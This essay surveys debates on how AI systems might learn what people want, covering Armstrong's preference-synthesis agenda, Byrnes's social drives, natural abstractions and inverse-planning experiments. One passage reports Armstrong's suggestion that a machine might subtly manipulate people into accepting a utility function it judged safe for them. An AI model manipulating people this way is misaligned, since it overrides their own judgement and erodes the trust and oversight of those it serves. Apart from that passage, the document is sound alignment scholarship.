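Armstrong found it hard to convince people that they would misread one another without special machinery, because it is difficult to imagine lacking it. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he therefore points to a familiar mistake, attributing motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. He thinks people make this mistake by applying the same machinery to things it doesn't fit. If the machinery were weaker, they would make fewer mistakes about the weather but more about each other. He concludes that it came from human evolution, not pure logic, and that humans and aliens would misread each other however much information they had.

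The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on that post, called dehumanisation the opposite error. He also doubts that looking human enough is all it takes to set off the machinery. A torturer finds it painful to empathise with his victim, so he quickly learns to stop empathising. A child enjoys empathising with a teddy bear and so keeps doing it.

They disagree about what a person loses by dehumanising others. In *Why do we sometimes de-humanize our fellow humans?*, Whitehouse and Barrett say it de-activates the capacity to empathise, by which they mean assessing other people's mental and emotional states. Byrnes thinks the main loss is of feeling, since a prison guard who regards the inmates as less than human can still see that one of them is trying to escape. Armstrong responds in *Dehumanisation errors* (2020) that understanding usually suffers too. People see hostile groups as more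 uniform and better organised than they are, and torturers extract less true information than ordinary interrogators do. The first example is stronger evidence, because torture might fail simply because people in pain will say anything. Psychologists also dispute the underlying idea, and *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) collects objections to it.

If wants are interpretations, Armstrong has to explain how anyone can be wrong about them. He answers that people's theories of mind are similar enough to form a rough universal theory, and that an error is a departure from it. By this definition, a whole town can be wrong about what a minority wants if most other people and the minority themselves disagree with the town. But humanity as a whole could not be wrong about what someone wants, at least in the broad outlines on which everyone agrees.

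### Getting the machinery into a machine

On this view, an AI system needs both data about behaviour and the human way of interpreting it. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong argues that designers will have to build a human theory of mind into an AI deliberately, and that this will be very hard because people can't easily describe their own.

A commenter replied that the same reasoning would apply to recognising pictures of cats, yet general learning methods do that better than anything programmers design specially for cats. Armstrong conceded that such methods might also work for theory of mind if engineers trained them on the right data, but said this would not settle cases where human preferences are undefined. This is a large concession, because people could then supply the assumptions through examples they have already interpreted, without building the machinery by hand.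 It does not affect his claim that the assumptions must come from people.

Armstrong sums up his position as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Designers can extract the assumptions people already use instead of working out the right ones from first principles. One critic asked why that should be any easier than learning people's values directly, since a person's way of judging others is just as hidden as their wants. Armstrong replied that a machine with the human method of judging others could apply it to anybody, while learning one person's values gives it no information about the next person's. He agreed that extracting the method is no easier, but he thinks both are possible if researchers can look inside the brain.

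### The 2019 research agenda

Armstrong set out a plan for doing this in 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as broadly a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The plan aims to produce a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world, for one person at a particular time.

Armstrong's plan starts from partial preferences. People constantly imagine two situations that differ in one respect and feel that one is better, as when someone wishes he were rich rather than poor, or avoids an alley for fear of being mugged. Armstrong proposes to treat these mental comparisons as the raw material of what a person wants. This avoids the theorem about behaviour, because two people who act identically may be making different comparisons. Armstrong acknowledges that treating the comparisons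 this way is still a normative assumption.

Nobody has more than a few such comparisons in mind at once, so the plan also includes those a person would make if asked a short question. The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create preferences that weren't there before. The machine then groups similar comparisons, extends each group *i* into a score *uᵢ* for all situations, gives it a weight *wᵢ* for how strongly the person feels, and adds them up:

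*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

Preferences about one's own preferences, or meta-preferences, change the weights. Suppose the woman in the café gives the taste of cake a weight of 3 and her health a weight of 2. Cake scores 1 for taste and 0 for health, and salad scores the reverse, so cake wins by 3 to 2. If she also wishes that sweet things tempted her less, and this halves the weight on taste, salad wins by 2 to 1.5. The procedure then classes her usual lunch as a mistake because of her own meta-preference.

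The plan also corrects for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the machine keeps his wish for happiness and respect but steers him away from the date. The plan doesn't correct for malice, so a cruel person's utility function will still be cruel. The result is therefore closer to Gabriel's informed preferences than to a person's interests.

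Armstrong gave the route at least a 10 percent chance of being possible, and a 95 percent chance of containing ideas very useful to other methods. The largest gap is in the first step, since nobody can yet read these comparisons from a brain. When a critic said that most neuroscientists would not expect to manage it within ten years, Armstrong admitted he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience. Even a perfect scan would leave choices to make. When the host imagines what her guest wants, her brain contains his preferences as well as her own, and the machine needs some way to identify which are hers.

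Extending the comparisons to unfamiliar situations is also difficult. One commenter values happy conscious experience but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having any, and Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet work that out either. Many people would reject a utility function simply because a machine had told them it was theirs. Armstrong suggested that, if the function was safe enough, the machine might subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the machine even less. Another commenter noted that once designers have chosen a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the machine to check its answer against. Armstrong hopes that most reasonable procedures would avoid disaster, partly because they would include the person's own strong preferences against disasters. He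 later worked through a simple case in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which led him to think there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

### Where concern for others may come from

Armstrong's machinery lets people interpret one another, but it doesn't make them care, since someone could interpret a drunk guest perfectly and still rob him. Byrnes has a related theory about why people care. He also thinks evolution gave people something essential, but he locates it in their drives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he rejects inborn modules for particular kinds of thinking and argues that the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns nearly everything from scratch, including what it means to want something. The hypothalamus and brainstem, two older regions, supply inborn rewards and punishments, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when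 hungry.

Evolution can't have wired a reward to the thought "my friend is unhappy" if the brain has to learn that thought. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Simple inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "this is a person". The brain learns to switch on the same signal when someone merely thinks about a person, much as people shudder when told there is a spider behind them. For a fraction of a second, the signal also turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's, so the older brain regions can treat it as information about how that person feels. They then produce a reward or punishment that depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and is stronger when the encounter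 seems important.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the results into four kinds of reward, based partly on whether the other person is thinking about the person who feels the reward.

| | The other person's attention is elsewhere | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| She sees a friend | Sympathy: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval: she wants the friend to like and admire her |
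| She sees an enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes is confident about the detectors but calls the circuit that produces these rewards speculative and oversimplified at best. Commenters noted that people admire rivals and feel compassion for wounded enemy soldiers, which a single friend-or-enemy switch doesn't easily explain.

Byrnes's argument that concern needs its own mechanism doesn't depend on these details. Beren Millidge had proposed that empathy arises by default, because a brain that learns to value its own happiness will tend to value similar-looking situations, including other people's happiness. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the brain learns to tell similar things apart, as someone who likes tofu but dislikes feta stops confusing them after the first bite. Watching a friend eat doesn't relieve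 one's own hunger, so any pleasure carried over from one's own meals should fade just as quickly. This argument is complicated by a study in which, according to USC Dornsife, psychologists linked a person's joy to rewards for the participants, who came to care more about that person and continued to do so after the rewards stopped. The effect was subtle, and it doesn't show that concern could arise without any inborn drive, but it suggests that learned concern can outlast the rewards that produced it.

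This kind of sympathy responds to how another person seems to feel, which can differ from what is good for them. It can also make people avoid noticing someone's distress, because noticing it distresses them too. Byrnes thinks this is one reason people dehumanise those who suffer.

For these reasons, Byrnes does not want engineers to copy human drives unchanged into a future AI that works like a brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he would leave out schadenfreude and provocation. He warns that a powerful system with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. The drive for approval, which in people grows into pride and respect for others' wishes, might prevent that, but he isn't sure it would survive in a machine that had no reason to fear getting caught. The system could also make either of the errors Armstrong described, by caring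 as little about people as people do about bacteria, or by using resources for the welfare of teddy bears.

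## The view that the grasp is learned like any other concept

People learn what a doorknob is without being born with a special ability to recognise doorknobs. In his 2020 comments on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Byrnes argued that people can learn what it is to want something in the same way. He agrees with Armstrong that people often understand each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, but doesn't think they need this ability to do so.

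### Doorknobs and a machine that floops

Byrnes argues that people sort what they perceive into categories before they have words for them. A child who hears "doorknob" on ten occasions works out which category came to mind every time and attaches the word to it. "Motivation" could be learned the same way. One example might be that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. Byrnes thinks an alien given ten such examples, along with plenty of unlabelled video of people, could form a similar concept. It would have to sort the world into categories roughly as people do, but it wouldn't need human drives or biases.

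A concept learned this way has blurry edges. People who see a very odd fitting on a door may not know whether to call it a doorknob, and they may be just as unsure how to answer odd questions about someone's motives. A mathematical definition would have to give an answer in every case. Byrnes sees little reason to think such a definition exists, though he understands why someone writing a specification for an AI system would hope for one.

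Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, however loose the category is, whereas motives are "interpretations that we put upon agents". Someone who knew every physical fact about the universe could still be unable to choose between two very different accounts of what an agent wants.

Byrnes answered with a story about a factory. A new worker shadows Alice, who a few times a day says the Big Machine is "flooping" again, whacks it, and says she thinks that fixed it. The worker gradually learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise, has a loose belt and has a gear out of place, though any of these signs can have exceptions and sometimes even Alice can't say whether the machine is flooping. An alien could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in much the same way, then "wants to braid their hair" and "wants to be accepted". After enough of these, it would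 have the general concept of wanting.

Flooping is a better comparison than the doorknob because it is a diagnosis rather than an object, and workers in another factory might group the same faults differently. The new worker can still learn to make the diagnosis as Alice does.

Byrnes also argued that none of this conflicts with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. He thought they had proved that there is no objectively best way to describe people as "boundedly rational" agents, which fall short of perfect rationality only because they can't work everything out. This didn't surprise him, since people aren't like that. Armstrong corrected him, saying that the theorem covers any agent pursuing a reward function, including one that is biased or inconsistent, or that knowingly acts against its own interests. Byrnes struck out "boundedly rational" but said that his point still stood, because a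 learner would never have to split behaviour into a reward function and a planner. It could build a model that predicts people without using any labels, and then form a loose category around examples that someone has labelled as "wanting".

### What the labels have to supply

Byrnes is right that the theorem doesn't rule this out. A labelled example gives a learner information that behaviour alone can't, as with the man making a sandwich in his kitchen.

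But somebody has to judge what a person wants before labelling an example, so the labels are normative assumptions that people supply case by case instead of as a general rule. Armstrong can accept this, and Byrnes can still say that nobody has to write the assumptions down as a formula or build a special module for them.

The exchange doesn't settle how many labels a learner needs. Byrnes says that the more labels there are, the less it matters how the learner generalises, and that with astronomically many it could look up each case in a table. Ten would be enough only for a learner that already sorts human behaviour in nearly the right way. For instance, Byrnes's own example applies to people in a "psychologically-normal state of mind", and Armstrong's alien, who thinks that sincere speech is public and emotional, would apply it to the wrong remarks. She would need more examples to learn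 what counts as normal, and perhaps still more to understand those examples.

Another commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* was more optimistic, because people can read animals once they learn the signs, and have long traded with distant peoples who thought very differently. These examples show that practice helps, but not that it would be enough for a learner that started with nothing in common with people.

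Byrnes and Armstrong were also discussing wants, not interests. A learner that had mastered the concept of wanting would know that the drunk guest wants his keys. To learn that having them would be bad for him, it would need other examples, such as "he'd have been better off in a taxi", and these are harder to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a general version of this problem. A fact is latent for someone who has no direct access to it, as Neptune was for most astronomers when Johann Galle could see it through his telescope. Developers can't give a system direct feedback on its answers about facts that are latent for them. Nobody can observe another person's interests directly, so anyone who labels examples of people being helped or harmed is recording a judgement. A learner trained on those labels learns to match the judgement, including any mistakes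 in it.

### Why genes may be unable to install the concept

Byrnes argues that people could learn to read one another without a special mechanism for it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to think they must learn it that way in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with the example of designers who want an AI system to care about trees. The system will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict where in its network that concept will end up. So nobody can write a program in advance that reads the system's estimate of how many trees there are.

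Turner thinks the same problem limits what genes can do:

1. People learn concepts such as death, family and cheating during their lives.
2. These concepts don't form at predictable places in the brain.
3. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to a signal only if the place where that signal appears is predictable.

Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that switches on when someone thinks about their family or suspects a scam. They can specify a detector for cute faces, because it can connect to cells in the eye that are always in the same place. Turner concludes that people's values and biases grow out of fairly simple inborn circuitry, including rewards and the brain's general methods of learning.

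His argument is about values and biases, but it also applies to judging other people's interests. Deciding that a friend's lunch was a lapse rather than what she really wanted requires concepts at least as abstract as that of being scammed. If genes can't locate those concepts, evolution can't have installed a rule about them. People might still share the assumptions Armstrong describes, because those with similar bodies, rewards and upbringings would tend to learn similar ones.

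Turner doubts that a circuit could find the concept of a person by checking a fixed position relative to simpler visual concepts, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit that checked the usual position would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about other people too.

The main objection is that genes don't need to locate a concept exactly if they can specify a crude stand-in for it. A newly hatched chick has an inborn circuit that responds to large, moving things nearby, which are nearly always its parents. The chick then learns to recognise its parents in detail, and the learned concept takes over. Because the inborn circuit is so crude, chicks sometimes become attached to a human or a glider. One commenter thinks empathy develops similarly, from inborn detectors like those Byrnes proposes. Turner replied that his argument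 allows for anything an animal can sense directly, but that he couldn't think of a stand-in that would reliably pick out "someone's cheating me".

Another critic pointed out that animals had elaborate systems for controlling hunger and fear long before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those systems, its concept of a dangerous man with a weapon is tied to fear from the start. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this link gives genes access to abstract concepts. He first put the probability that genes have such access at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

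Under both objections, people still learn the finished concept, and the only dispute is how much inborn guidance they get. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise Turner's view. A reply to it offers a guess that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. People have only about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Still, a few thousand lines could do a lot to steer what people learn about each other.

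Reading other people may be learned even though it feels immediate. A commenter on Turner's post cited research from the 1960s on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal. On average, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suggested that people acquire the illusion by growing up among the square corners of modern buildings. If so, a perception can feel immediate and still depend on what a person has learned.

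### Whether different learners reach the same concepts

Byrnes's alien can learn from a few labels only if it already sorts the world roughly as people do. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it would. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its effect on the rest of the gearbox can be summarized by one number, its angle of rotation. Wentworth thinks most of the world can be summarized in this way, and that many kinds of minds will therefore find the same useful summaries. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he splits the idea into three claims, which are easier to accept for a box of gas than for a person's interests.

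| Claim | For a box of gas | For a person's interests |
|---|---|---|
| A short summary contains all the information that matters far away | Energy, volume and the number of particles are enough | What is good for someone would have to explain much of what happens around them |
| These summaries are people's everyday concepts | People talk about temperature | People talk about being "better off" |
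| Many kinds of learner use roughly the same summaries | An alien physicist would have a concept of temperature | An alien or an AI system would have a concept of being better off |

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one observer's concept is guaranteed to be translatable into another's. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, such as two well-separated portions of a gas, and let Λ be a concept the first observer uses to explain how they are related. Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

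- **Mediation:** *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Someone can work out Λ from either part alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. If a second observer makes the same predictions using a different concept, Λ′, that also meets the mediation condition, then Λ′ must carry all the information the two parts share. That includes Λ, which can be worked out from either part, so anyone who knows Λ′ can work out Λ. No weaker condition gives this guarantee, because the second observer could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as the concept, and Λ would have to be recoverable from either one. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, but some parts of the world have no natural concept connecting them.

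A want might come close to meeting these conditions. A year of a woman's lunches and a year of her visits to the doctor might each show how much she cares about her health, and her caring might explain why the two are correlated. But the theorem guarantees only that observers can translate between their concepts, and adding a minus sign is enough to translate the right account of her wants into its opposite. So even if the hypothesis is true, a learner may still need a person to tell it whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

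That should take only a few labels, which is what Byrnes needs. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear each word.

The main objection is that "interest" may not be a natural concept. Wentworth's hypothesis covers the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, and these could all be natural concepts even if "good for her" is not. Natural concepts are useful for prediction. If an observer already knows what the drunk guest wants, what he believes and how much he has drunk, learning that driving would be bad for him does little to help predict what he will do next. But the observer does need the concept to predict the host, who hides the keys because she thinks driving would be bad for the guest. Anyone who has to predict people therefore has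 a reason to learn their concept of interest, even if predicting the rest of the world doesn't require it.

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a similar view of "good", guessing that different kinds of agents won't reliably arrive at the concept but that it could be natural for an agent trying to predict humans. Another thinks human cultures share it because humans evolved as social primates who cooperate with non-relatives, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share it. If they are right, we can't expect every intelligent mind to discover what is good for people. That matters less for a system that learns from people, because it needs the human concept. The same is true of the objection in *An Ontology of Representations* that AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as seen through human instruments and theories, not on reality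 itself.

Some evidence suggests that neural networks converge. Researchers can compare two networks by listing which items each one represents as most similar to a given item, and counting how many items are on both lists. Earlier work suggested that networks become more alike overall as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent overall convergence, but items still had similar close neighbours across networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links. More capable networks shared more of these links, so the similarity extends beyond close neighbours, but exact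 distances matched much less well.

These experiments used images, videos and text descriptions, not judgements about anyone's welfare. If such judgements follow the same pattern, two learners might agree that taking a drunk man's keys is like taking matches from a toddler, but disagree about how similar either is to taking cigarettes from a smoker.

### Human writing as a source of labels

People have been labelling examples in writing for thousands of years, so they don't have to do it specially for a machine. "He lent his brother the money and regretted it for years" describes a choice and marks it as a mistake. Advice columns, obituaries, court judgments and novels are full of remarks about who was hurt, who was helped, and who should have known better. Even single words such as "tempted", "relapsed" and "bullied" sort what people do into wants, mistakes and pressure from others.

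Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that human writing also contains a lot of implicit information about which lives seem enviable or pitiable. They estimate that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, correctly inferred which life story most Americans would prefer in about 86 to 92 percent of pairs. Preferences can differ from interests, but the model made these inferences without being given any rules about what makes a life go well.

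Writing is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. A record of someone saying "that was a mistake" becomes a label only when a designer decides to treat such remarks as mostly true, and that decision is a normative assumption. But it is a single assumption that most people would accept, and it replaces an enormous number of separate judgements about cake, wine and car keys.

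Text also helps with the problem of reversed wants. To predict what people write, a model has to use the word "wants" as they do. A designer can therefore ask it in ordinary language what somebody wants and get an answer that follows human usage, whatever happens inside the model. Writing contains many of the corrections that Armstrong's alien lacked, such as "he was only being polite".

The labels in human writing are still uneven. Writers flatter, advertise and take revenge, and they often call something good for a person when they mean they approve of it. They also write far more about common situations than rare ones.

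### Central cases and strange ones

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a more modest view than Wentworth's. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast, though their ancestors were very different. In the same way, learners with similar data and tasks may come to share concepts, but their concepts may differ when their data or tasks do.

The main example is image classifiers, which label a photograph of an apple as an apple, just as people do. But adding a faint, barely visible pattern to the photograph can make a classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. The classifier's concept matches the human one on ordinary photographs but differs on altered ones, and testing it on more ordinary photographs of apples could not have revealed the difference.

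A learned concept of interest might differ from the human one in the same way. A model may have read many accounts of people harmed by drink or helped by friends, but very few about whether it would be good for a widow to take a pill that ended her grief overnight. People have no settled answer to some questions like this, so the model has nothing definite to match. On others, people would agree at once, as they do about the apple, but the model might confidently give a different answer. Armstrong has worked on this problem under the name concept extrapolation, which AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as extending a concept sensibly to new situations, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

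Changing how a system learns can bring its concepts closer to human ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers. The classifiers became much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, an attacker had to add a dark outline and make the white areas look like snow. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a concept of someone's interests, which has no resolution to vary.

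## The view that the grasp can be written as a probabilistic model

Byrnes sees little reason to think that a mathematical definition of wanting exists. A group of cognitive scientists has nevertheless written a probabilistic model of part of how people work out what someone wants. They propose that an observer assumes other people act roughly rationally, considers how a person with each possible set of wants would behave, and reasons backwards from the behaviour to the wants. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision. An observer recovers the wants that led someone to plan their actions, much as vision recovers a scene from an image. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls probabilistic methods of this kind the mainstream way to handle uncertainty in attempts to give machines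 a theory of mind.

### A walk past the nearer café

The model starts with a formula for how likely a person with certain wants is to take an action:

*P*(action | wants) ∝ exp(*β* × utility)

Utility is what the action is worth to her if those are her wants, minus its drawbacks for her. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so an observer calculates the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by the total to get its probability. The number *β* is how rational the observer assumes she is. At 0 she picks at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the best option. If it is negative, she tends to pick worse options.

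Suppose a woman walks past one café to reach another, and the extra walk lowers her utility by 1 unit. If she likes the far café 2 units more, going there leaves her 1 unit better off overall, and with *β* = 2 she does so with probability 0.88. If she likes both equally, going there leaves her 1 unit worse off, and the probability is only 0.12.

The observer then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, her walk raises the probability that she prefers the far café to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. Other values of *β* lead to very different conclusions.

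| Assumed *β* | Chance of the walk if she prefers the far café | Chance of the walk if she likes both equally | Probability that she prefers it, after one walk | After two walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The woman does the same thing in every row, so the observer's conclusions differ because of what he assumes about her rationality. Watching her again doesn't correct a bad assumption, and it makes the observer in the last row surer of the wrong answer. His prior belief also matters. If the far café were known to be dirty and he had started at 10 percent, one walk with *β* = 2 would bring him only to 45 percent.

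In this formula, *β* and utility appear only as a product, so the explanation that flips both signs fits equally well. Modellers get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming that *β* is positive.

### Tests with mazes and puppets

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

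Their ratings took account of what the dot could have done instead. When it went around a solid wall, they rated two goals on the far side about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to one of those goals, the same path made them doubt that goal, since a dot heading there would have gone through the gap.

In a second experiment, another 16 people watched a whole path and judged which goal the dot was heading for at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw a dot's previous paths and predicted its route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared these answers with three versions of their model and with a simple rule that uses only the dot's latest move. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

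| What the model assumes about the dot | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but no version did best in all three experiments, and the simple rule did almost as well as the best version in the first. The best-fitting *β* also changed across the experiments, from 2 to 0.5 to 5. People may have expected less orderly aliens in the second experiment because they read in the instructions that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. Since a dot doesn't want anything, the correlations measure how well the model agrees with human observers, not whether the observers were right.

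Children seem to weigh costs against rewards in a similar way. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that people of all ages assume others choose the option with the greatest reward minus cost. In one of their experiments, five-year-olds saw a puppet take crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each snack once, yet the children said that it preferred crackers.

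In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers to cookies and a second liked both equally. The crackers were on a high box, the cookies were on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, though neither had tried. Two-year-olds watched one puppet start a musical toy easily and another struggle with it, then both refuse to help a parent with the toy. They judged the clumsier puppet nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

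Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present this as a theory of how people think others act, not of how people actually act. Economists have found many situations in which people don't maximise utility, but this doesn't count against the theory, just as a mistaken everyday idea of physics can still help someone catch a ball.

They also acknowledge that different combinations of costs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. The woman who walks to the far café may like the two cafés equally and enjoy the walk. They suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for another explanation only when this assumption doesn't fit. This default is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, and stating it precisely is progress, since he worried that people can't easily describe their normative assumptions.

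### A formula for helping

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to people who care about one another's goals. They defined the reward of someone who responds to another person as

reward = *ρ* × (the other person's expected reward) − (the cost of one's own action)

*ρ* is positive for someone who helps and negative for someone who hinders, and its size is how much they care about the other person compared with their own effort. The formula covers pushing someone towards a goal, clearing a path and stepping aside, without a separate rule for each.

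Twenty adults watched 96 clips of a large figure and a small one in a maze with a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. They judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. Overall, the two models were fairly close, with correlations with the adults' judgments of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. For judgments of helping and hindering, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.44. The cue model also did badly when the researchers fitted it to clips without a boulder and tested it on clips with one, with a correlation of 0.42. They tuned inverse planning somewhat too, by choosing parameter ranges that suited the clips.

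In one clip, the small figure was about to reach the flower when the large figure pushed it that way. People saw this as help, but the model didn't classify it as help because the small figure would have got there anyway and pushing takes effort. People also help with hopeless projects, which this formula can't explain.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in a person's good is that this definition counts a host who hides her guest's car keys as hindering him, because she lowers his chance of getting what he is trying to get. Most people would call it help. To classify it as help, the model would need to represent the guest's false belief that he can drive, but it assumes that every figure knows the whole maze.

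### Adding ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two common kinds of error into the planner. The first is false belief. The simulated person may walk to a noodle shop that has closed because he thinks it is open.

The second is giving too much weight to rewards that come soon. In their model, a reward that is *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures the person's impatience. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. He also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, he switches to the $100.

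To see how this produces temptation, suppose a donut is very pleasant at first and unpleasant soon afterwards, while a vegetarian meal is better in the long run. The woman sets out for the vegetarian café, 12 steps away, and the donut shop is on her route after 10 steps. The numbers below are illustrative and use *k* = 1.

| | Donut shop | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arrival | 6 | 1 |
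| Reward one step later | −4 | 3 |
| Total without discounting | 2 | 4 |
| Discounted value when she sets out | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Discounted value at the donut shop's door | 4.00 | 1.08 |

A person sets out for a vegetarian café because it looks better from a distance, but she passes a donut shop on the way and eats a donut. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In a model without temptation, the detour would look irrational, but in a model that includes it, the detour is evidence that she wants the vegetarian meal and doesn't trust herself to resist the donut.

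Their program calculates how probable different combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience and *β* are, given what the person did. In one test, the data were three trips by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the vegetarian café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café trip as random.

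Fifty people judged the same three trips, and 54 percent of them thought she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It does show that many people don't assume a person prefers what she chooses most often. In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person preferred the café rated most highly the explanations that she gave in to temptation or avoided it. When people knew nothing about her and wrote their own explanations, more of them mentioned false beliefs or a liking for a particular donut shop.

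The model also assumes that her total without discounting is what she really prefers and that her impatience is the error. The data can't settle whether this is right. At the donut shop's door, she might say that the mistake was planning to eat salad. Most people would side with her earlier self, as they would with the drunk guest's sober self.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Some wrong assumptions do little damage. If an observer thinks a person chooses between two equally distant cafés more carefully than she does, he will underestimate how much she prefers one café, but he will still know which one it is.

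Leaving out temptation is worse. An observer who uses the basic formula with *β* = 2, and sees the woman eat donuts on two trips out of three, has to conclude that she likes them more, by about 0.35 units if distance makes no difference. If she keeps choosing in the same proportions for a year, his estimate stays the same and he becomes more certain of it. He also can't detect the mistake by checking his predictions, because he expects donuts two times out of three and is right.

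Suppose he tries to help by having donuts delivered to her every day. According to the totals in the table, each donut is worth 2 units to her and each vegetarian meal is worth 4. She averaged about 2.7 units per meal without his help and gets 2 with it, so he has made her life worse even though he learned her habits accurately.

Watching her in more varied situations could reveal part of the mistake. If the donut shop moved to another street, she would probably go to the café much more often, which the temptation model predicts and the basic formula doesn't. Data can favour one account of a person's errors over another, but never over the sign-flipped version of the same account, because both predict the same behaviour.

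Researchers can also estimate the size of each error from data. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), using three language models that played games about money and a shared environment with scripted partners. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them, and the environment. They also estimated *β* and four other departures from perfect choice, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating the previous move.

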